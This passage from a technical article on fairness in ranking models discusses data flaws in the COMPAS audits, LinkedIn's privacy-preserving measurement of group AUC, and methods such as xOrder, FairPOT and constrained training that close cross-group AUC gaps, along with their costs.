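The false positive rates depend only on non-reoffenders, so they don't change. The false negative rates barely change because the extra reoffenders had similar scores to the others (62% of them were flagged, against 63% of the others). For the same reason, Barenstein found very little effect on the ROC curve. The xAUCs should be equally robust, since they too depend only on the distribution of scores within each outcome.

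The arguments from calibration and base rates are more affected. The reoffending rates of 51% and 39% that Chouldechova used are both too high. Northpointe described the share of flagged defendants who reoffended as roughly equal between the groups, but after correction the difference grows from four percentage points to six.

Other errors do affect rankings. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found wrong matches in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. If a share α of the recorded positives are really negatives, a share β of the recorded negatives are really positives, and these mistakes are unrelated to the score, then

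measured AUC = ½ + (1 − α − β)(true AUC − ½).

Wrong matches at ProPublica's rate, spread evenly over both outcomes, would lower an AUC of 0.74 by less than 0.02. Error rates that differ between groups are more serious. If two groups both have a true AUC of 0.80, but α and β are both 0.1 in the first group and zero in the second, the measured AUC is 0.74 for the first group and 0.80 for the second.

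Barenstein lists further problems with ProPublica's data. ProPublica calculated defendants' ages as of the date it collected the data, not the date they were screened. It found no case information for 719 of 11,757 people, and it dropped another block of 756 for no clear reason. The records may also miss crimes that people committed after leaving Florida. Prison time makes some outcomes unobservable. Even among non-reoffenders screened before mid-January 2014, about one in ten had not spent two years outside jail and prison by the time the data ended.

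Bao and colleagues add that the two-year follow-up counts arrests made after a case had closed, although a pretrial tool should predict only what happens before then. They also question the racial categories. One study of criminal justice data found that officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people designated as Black. In other pretrial data, the outcome is a missed court date, which researchers often call flight, but many people miss court because of work or transport difficulties, which vary with race and class. Bao and colleagues also cite evidence that the chance of arrest varies with race even for violent crime, so these arrests may not be a neutral measure either.

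They advise researchers not to use COMPAS as a generic example for new fairness methods and to prefer well-designed simulations. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, passes on similar advice. Researchers still use the data to draw conclusions about criminal justice. For example, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) estimates racial bias in the data at 12% to 19%. Because of the data's flaws, the COMPAS audits in earlier sections are weak evidence about the size of any disparity in American courts.

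### When group membership is uncertain

Many companies don't know their users' race. About 6% of LinkedIn's American members have reported theirs, and those who did may not be typical. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes LinkedIn's system for measuring fairness without assigning anyone to a group. The system uses census tables of surnames and local populations to estimate the probability that a member belongs to each of six racial or ethnic groups. It combines these estimates with members' own reports, after randomly changing about 5% of the reports to protect privacy.

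The system's design includes a within-group AUC that weights each pair by the chance that both people belong to the group. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that positive *i* belongs to group *g*, and *p*ₖ the same for negative *k*, then

AUC(*g*) = Σ *p*ᵢ*p*ₖ𝟙(*s*ᵢ > *s*ₖ) / Σ *p*ᵢ*p*ₖ,

where the sums cover a random sample of pairs and 𝟙 is 1 if the positive has the higher score and 0 otherwise. Replacing *p*ₖ with the negative's probability of belonging to another group would give an xAUC.

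Two teams share the calculation so that neither sees all the data. The product team, which has the scores and outcomes, checks which pairs are in the right order and encrypts the answers. The fairness team, which has the group probabilities, multiplies each encrypted answer by the pair's weight and adds up the results, using a form of encryption that allows both operations without decryption. It then multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same random number and sends both to the product team, which decrypts them and divides, cancelling the random number.

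The measure flags a disparity when the overall AUC exceeds a group's AUC by more than a tolerance τ. LinkedIn hasn't yet published a value for τ or put this measure into production, although the system already runs other ranking measures. Like other criteria based on within-group AUCs, the measure would miss a constant shift in one group's scores.

Uncertain membership also makes real gaps look smaller. Suppose two groups are equally large and have equal base rates. Half the population has an 80% chance of belonging to *a* and the other half a 20% chance, and these probabilities are accurate. On average, a member of *a* then counts 0.68 towards *a*'s figures and 0.32 towards *b*'s. If the probabilities are otherwise unrelated to the scores, the measured gaps in AUC and xAUC are both 36% of their true size (0.68² − 0.32² = 0.36). The COMPAS gap of 0.209 would be measured as 0.075.

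LinkedIn's probabilities seem to be at least this vague for most members, since the highest of a member's six surname-and-location probabilities is below 0.825 in 90% of cases. A group's estimated AUC can also be too low, because members who live in mixed neighbourhoods get less weight and the model may work better for them than for the rest of the group.

Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that uncertain labels pull measured disparities towards zero, and that their confidence intervals cover sampling error but not errors in the group probabilities. The system counts a disparity as significant only if the groups' intervals don't all overlap, which is a strict test. With equal standard errors, two 95% intervals separate only when the estimates differ by 3.9 standard errors, whereas a direct test of the difference requires 2.8. In production, the system found no significant racial disparity in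 two of LinkedIn's ranking models, but it could have missed a moderate one because of the strict test and the bias towards zero.

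## Changing scores to meet a criterion, and the cost

A developer who finds a gap too large to be due to chance can try to remove it by adjusting the existing model's scores, usually for one group only, or by training a new model that has to meet the criterion. Adjusting scores is quicker and works even when a vendor won't let the developer change the model. Training offers more freedom because it can also change the order of people within each group.

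### Stretching one group's scores

Kallus and Zhou tried a simple adjustment. They left one group's scores alone and replaced each score *s* in the other group with

1 / (1 + exp(−(α*s* + β))).

This curve rises with *s* whenever α is positive, so it preserves the order within the group, and both within-group AUCs stay the same. Only the order of cross-group pairs can change. Kallus and Zhou fixed β at −2 and searched for the α between 0 and 5 that brought the two xAUCs closest together. On COMPAS, where the positives are non-reoffenders, the best α was 4.70. With that α, a Black defendant's estimated chance of not reoffending rises to 0.59 if it was 0.50, and to 0.78 if it was 0.70.

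| Data | xAUC(*a*, *b*) | xAUC(*b*, *a*) | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.604 → 0.724 | 0.813 → 0.716 | 0.743 → 0.730 |
| Adult | 0.865 → 0.895 | 0.944 → 0.898 | 0.905 → 0.902 |
| Framingham | 0.795 → 0.761 | 0.737 → 0.758 | 0.771 → 0.772 |
| German credit | 0.708 → 0.753 | 0.802 → 0.760 | 0.798 → 0.779 |

The xAUCs before adjustment are the averages from Kallus and Zhou's audit, but the overall AUCs seem to come from different test data. In the audit of German credit, the balanced xAUCs for positives were 0.712 and 0.791. The overall AUC should lie between them, but it is given as 0.798. The changes in the table are therefore approximate.

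Overall AUC changes little, but the changes for each group are larger. On COMPAS, Black non-reoffenders ranked as riskier than white reoffenders in 40% of pairs before the adjustment and 28% after it. White non-reoffenders ranked as riskier than Black reoffenders in 19% of pairs before and 28% after. Pairs of the second kind are more common, so the total number of misranked pairs hardly changed.

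Another adjustment changes one group's scores so that the two groups have the same true positive rate at every threshold. Kallus and Zhou prove that the xAUC gap then equals AUC(*b*) − AUC(*a*). With the audit's figures, the gap would shrink from −0.209 to −0.036 on COMPAS and disappear on Framingham, where the within-group AUCs are equal.

### Merging two ranked lists

A ranking of members of two groups is a merge of two lists, one for each group. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduces xOrder, which searches the possible merges directly instead of looking for a curve that produces a good one. It keeps the order within each list.

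Merges with similar xAUC gaps can differ greatly in accuracy. The scores of the ten loan applicants had an AUC of 0.78 and a gap of −0.75. If the bank raises group *a*'s applicants at 75, 60 and 50 to 88, 86 and 84, just below *b*'s applicant at 90, the gap becomes 0.11 and the AUC rises to 0.86. If the bank instead moves only the applicants at 75 and 60, placing them above everyone in *b*, the gap becomes −0.17 but the AUC falls to 0.70. In an example with nine cases, Cui and colleagues found two merges with no gap, one with an AUC of 0.56 and the other with an AUC of 0.83.

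xOrder looks for the merge with the highest value of

AUC − λ |xAUC(*a*, *b*) − xAUC(*b*, *a*)|,

where a larger λ puts more weight on closing the gap. Trying every merge would take far too long, so the algorithm fills in a grid. The cell in row *i* and column *j* holds the best list it has found for the top *i* members of *a* and the top *j* of *b*. Such a list must end with either *a*'s *i*-th member or *b*'s *j*-th. The algorithm therefore takes the two neighbouring cells, adds the missing person to each list, and keeps whichever list scores better on the cross-group pairs already settled. The last cell holds the full ranking.

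With λ = 0, this procedure finds the merge with the highest AUC. With a positive λ, it can miss the best merge, because a list that it discards early might have led to a smaller gap later. When λ is very large, the gap in the training data is at most 1 divided by the smaller of two counts, *a*'s positives and *b*'s negatives. If *a* has 50 positives and *b* has more than 50 negatives, the gap is at most 0.02.

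Setting λ to zero also helps test whether the scores are comparable between the groups. If scores equal people's true risks, any change to the original merge lowers the AUC. If a new merge raises the AUC among people whose data weren't used to choose it, the original scores were not comparable, and part of the gap came from an error in the model rather than a difference in risk.

To score new people, Cui and colleagues turn the merged list back into numbers. If two members of *b* land between members of *a* who score 0.8 and 0.5, the two from *b* receive 0.7 and 0.6. A new member of *b* whose original score is halfway between the original scores of those two gets 0.65.

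The researchers tested xOrder on COMPAS, Adult, Framingham and two sets of intensive-care records. With a linear model, both xOrder and the logistic adjustment brought the xAUC gap close to zero on almost every data set, and xOrder usually kept a higher AUC. On Adult, both nearly closed a gap of 0.11, but xAUC(*a*, *b*) was 0.896 with xOrder and 0.879 with the logistic adjustment. xOrder also brought the groups' cross-ROC curves closer together, while the logistic adjustment did not, even when the areas under the curves matched. With RankBoost, scores were distributed differently in the training and test data, and the logistic adjustment left larger gaps than xOrder on Adult and COMPAS.

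With more than two groups, there may be no single group whose scores need raising. For example, if three groups have the scores 2, 4 and 9; 1, 6 and 8; and 3, 5 and 7, then members of the first group outscore members of the second in five of the nine possible pairs, and the second group outscores the third, and the third the first, equally often. Cui and colleagues handle several groups by merging two groups' lists and then merging each remaining list into the result in turn.

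### Moving only the top scores

*FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adjusts only the top share λ of group *b*'s scores. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. For scores on a line, with movement measured by squared distance, the best plan matches percentiles, so a person at the 90th percentile of *b* gets the score at the 90th percentile of *a*. With λ = 0 nothing changes, and with λ = 1 the two groups end up with nearly the same distribution of scores.

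Matching the groups' whole score distributions can create an xAUC gap. Suppose negatives' scores follow N(0, 1) and positives' follow N(1, 1) in both groups, but 10% of *b* and 50% of *a* are positive. The score meets separation and has no xAUC gap. Moving all of *b*'s scores to match *a*'s percentiles would raise them by about 0.4 and open a gap of nearly 0.2. A developer who uses FairPOT therefore has to choose λ by measuring the gap.

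A partial adjustment also creates a jump in scores at the edge of the chosen share. Suppose λ is 0.3, and 30% of group *b* scores above 0.45 while 30% of group *a* scores above 0.55. Someone in *b* just above 0.45 moves to about 0.55, while someone just below 0.45 keeps their original score.

Liu and colleagues compared FairPOT with xOrder, the logistic adjustment and a method that moves both groups to a shared distribution. They used simulated data, COMPAS, the Bank marketing data and 43,945 clinical records for predicting autism. FairPOT had the highest AUC for any given gap on the first three datasets, and for most gaps on the autism data. The shared-distribution method gave a smaller gap on the autism data but a much lower AUC. On the same data, FairPOT took 6 minutes, xOrder 35 minutes and the logistic adjustment about a second.

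A second version adjusts only the highest scores, such as the top 10% for autism. On three of the four data sets, nearly every setting improved both the gap and the AUC within this top region compared with the original model. But Liu and colleagues had also trained a new neural network to rank the top region well. On the autism data, that step alone raised the AUC in the top region from 0.63 to 0.75, so the transport doesn't account for all of the improvement.

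Their COMPAS test also shows why a smaller gap may not help the group it is meant to help. The groups were men and women, the positives were reoffenders, and Liu and colleagues called women the disadvantaged group. Women's risk scores were lower, so FairPOT raises the highest of them, and more women who will reoffend then outrank men who won't. If high scores lead to detention, the adjustment harms the women whose scores it raises.

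### Training under constraints

The second route builds the criterion into training, as Beutel and colleagues' penalty and the pointwise ROC constraints do. Narasimhan and colleagues proposed two objectives based on the table of accuracies A(*i* > *j*):

- The constrained objective maximises the overall AUC while keeping every difference between two cross-group accuracies within a tolerance ε.
- The worst-case objective maximises the lowest number among the overall AUC and the cross-group accuracies. It doesn't require any of them to be equal.

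Neither is easy to optimise, because a tiny change to a model usually leaves every pair in the same order and so doesn't show which direction to adjust the model. The researchers therefore set up a game between two algorithms. One improves the model using smooth approximations of the accuracies, and the other raises the weight on whichever constraints the model violates, measured with the true accuracies. The game produces a small set of models, each with a probability. The guarantee holds on average over random draws from this set, so a person's score can depend on which model is drawn.

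The table shows each method's test AUC, with the fairness gap in brackets. Most gaps are between cross-group accuracies. For business search, the gap is between the average accuracies for chain and non-chain businesses, and for crime, it is between pairs ordered by the percentage of Black residents.

| Data | No constraint | Constrained | Worst case | Beutel's penalty | Logistic adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
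| Simulated | 0.92 (0.28) | 0.86 (0.01) | 0.86 (0.02) | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.91 (0.12) |
| Business search | 0.70 (0.06) | 0.68 (0.00) | 0.68 (0.07) | 0.69 (0.05) | 0.66 (0.00) |
| Comments with "gay" | 0.97 (0.10) | 0.96 (0.01) | 0.94 (0.02) | 0.95 (0.01) | 0.97 (0.04) |
| Expert search | 0.53 (0.96) | 0.54 (0.10) | 0.54 (0.14) | 0.55 (0.09) | 0.45 (0.65) |
| Crime | 0.93 (0.18) | 0.81 (0.04) | 0.86 (0.04) | 0.91 (0.10) | not applicable |

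Constrained training had the smallest gap, or tied for it, everywhere except expert search, where the constraints slightly raised the AUC, probably because they stopped the model from relying on gender. For the comments, reweighting the training data was simpler and did about as well as any of these methods. Making toxic comments equally common among comments with and without the word "gay" cut the gap to 0.014 and left the AUC at 0.97.

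A model can also come closer to meeting a criterion with almost no loss of accuracy. In another test, a model predicted law students' undergraduate grades. When trained without a constraint, it correctly ordered 49% of pairs in which a man had a higher grade than a woman, and 80% of pairs in which the woman's grade was higher. With the constraint, the figures were 65% and 67%. Accuracy within each sex didn't change, and the average squared error rose only from 0.142 to 0.143.

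Training on pairs is slow with large data sets, since 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives make 10 million pairs. Yao, Lin and Yang (2022), in *Stochastic Methods for AUC Optimization subject to AUC-based Fairness Constraints*, avoid this by giving each pair a squared penalty for missing a target margin *c*. The average penalty over all pairs is

E[(S₊ − S₋ − *c*)²] = Var(S₊) + Var(S₋) + (μ₊ − μ₋ − *c*)².

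The right-hand side depends only on the mean and variance of each class, so the algorithm can update the model one person at a time. The same method works for any two sets of people, so it applies to both within-group and cross-group AUCs.

The squared penalty is a crude approximation of misranking. With *c* = 1, a pair in the right order by a margin of 3 gets the same penalty as a pair in the wrong order by 1. On Adult, COMPAS and the Bank data, Yao and colleagues' method generally gave a better trade-off than Beutel's penalty, the logistic adjustment and the two-player game. On Bank it did worse when the developer wanted a very small gap. The researchers think this is because the approximation was poor there, so they had to set a much stricter constraint than they wanted.

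Constraints also depend on accurate group labels. In the earlier example of uncertain membership, measured gaps were 36% of their true size. A developer who kept the measured gap below 0.02 could still leave a true gap of nearly 0.06.

### Why the reported costs don't form a league table

The papers use the same few data sets but often measure different things, so their results are less comparable than they look. On COMPAS, Cui and colleagues compare white defendants with everyone else and treat non-reoffenders as the positives, while Liu and colleagues compare men with women and treat reoffenders as the positives. Their samples contain 6,167 and 7,214 people, respectively. The starting models also differ, and a weak model may have more room to improve than a strong one.

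Papers set up even the same method differently. Kallus and Zhou fixed β at −2 for their logistic adjustment, while Narasimhan and colleagues tried four values. Each new method also tends to perform best in the paper that introduces it. xOrder outperformed the other methods in Cui and colleagues' tests but did worse than FairPOT in Liu and colleagues' tests.

Researchers often present results as curves, drawn from test data, that show the AUC at each size of gap. A developer has to pick a setting before seeing how it performs on new people, and so will often do worse than the best points on the curve. Differences of 0.01 between methods also mean little, because the gap on a COMPAS test set has a standard error of about 0.03.

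Comparisons within a paper are more reliable, and they suggest that closing a cross-group gap often lowers AUC by between 0 and 0.03 when the order within groups can stay the same. The loss is larger when the constraints cover more. In Narasimhan and colleagues' simulation, equalising the cross-group accuracies lowered the AUC from 0.92 to 0.86, and constraining the within-group accuracies as well lowered it to 0.75.

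### Treating people differently by group

All three adjustments of finished scores require each person's group, and they give different new scores to people with the same original score. Critics can call this disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race. Kallus and Zhou note that laws against it tend to require one threshold for all groups. Adjusting scores doesn't avoid this problem. A shared threshold of 0.59 on their adjusted COMPAS scores is equivalent to thresholds on the original scores of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.59 for white defendants. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids adjusting employment test scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

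Constrained training needs group labels only while the model learns, so the finished model can apply one formula to everyone without knowing anyone's group. But the developer still chose that formula for its effect on groups, which might matter to a court. Some researchers also include the group trait as an input. Narasimhan and colleagues used gender in their model for expert search and the percentage of Black residents in their model for crime.

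The objection is also weak when the groups aren't groups of people. No one has a legal right to have comments containing "gay" scored by the same formula as other comments, or chain restaurants by the same formula as independent ones.

### Losing calibration

If the original COMPAS scores were calibrated, the logistic adjustment makes them miscalibrated. Among defendants with an adjusted score of 0.59, 59% of the white defendants and 50% of the Black defendants would not reoffend, so a judge who took the score at face value would underestimate the Black defendants' risk. Better methods can't avoid this conflict when one group's share of people rises steadily with a calibrated score. Such a score always has an xAUC gap, so closing the gap means giving up calibration.

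One reply is that a score used only to order a list doesn't have to be a probability. A clinic could use adjusted scores to decide whom to call first and give doctors the original risk estimates. Doctors then wouldn't mistake the adjusted scores for risk estimates, but the clinic would still call some lower-risk patients before higher-risk ones. The reply is stronger when the original scores were wrong for one group, because patients with equal adjusted scores may then have more similar risks. The merge with λ = 0 is one way to check this.

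Kallus and Zhou share these doubts about adjusting risk scores and cite the impossibility results. They published their adjustment partly to show how much distortion equal xAUCs would require.

### Making one group's ranking worse

An equality criterion doesn't set the level at which groups must be equal, so a method can meet it by doing worse for the better-served group. Philosophers call this levelling down. It happened when Narasimhan and colleagues used constrained training for business search. The original model's accuracy was 0.77 for chains and 0.71 for other businesses. Constrained training brought both to about 0.71, lowering accuracy by 0.05 for chains and raising it by less than 0.01 for the others.

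The simulation with four constrained accuracies was worse. The first three columns of figures below are for the original model, constrained training and worst-case training.

| Positive from | Negative from | Original | Constrained | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| majority | majority | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| majority | minority | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| minority | majority | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
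| minority | minority | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Constrained training lowered three of the four accuracies, including the one within the minority group. The worst-case model was more accurate than the constrained model on all four, with about the same largest gap (0.05), so most of the loss was unnecessary. The proposal in *Minimax AUC Fairness* has the same aim as the worst-case objective.

A weakness of the worst-case objective is that it can leave or even widen the gap in accuracy between groups. In the business search, it raised accuracy to 0.80 for chains and 0.73 for other businesses, but the gap grew slightly. Someone who objects to the gap itself would reject this result, while someone who wants accurate rankings for each group would prefer it.

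When a bank has a fixed number of loans, moving *a*'s repayers up the list must move some of *b*'s applicants down. This loss to *b*, the better-served group, is not levelling down, because *a*'s repayers get the loans. Lower accuracy within a group is harder to defend, because it gives loans to some of the group's defaulters instead of its repayers and need not help anyone in the other group.
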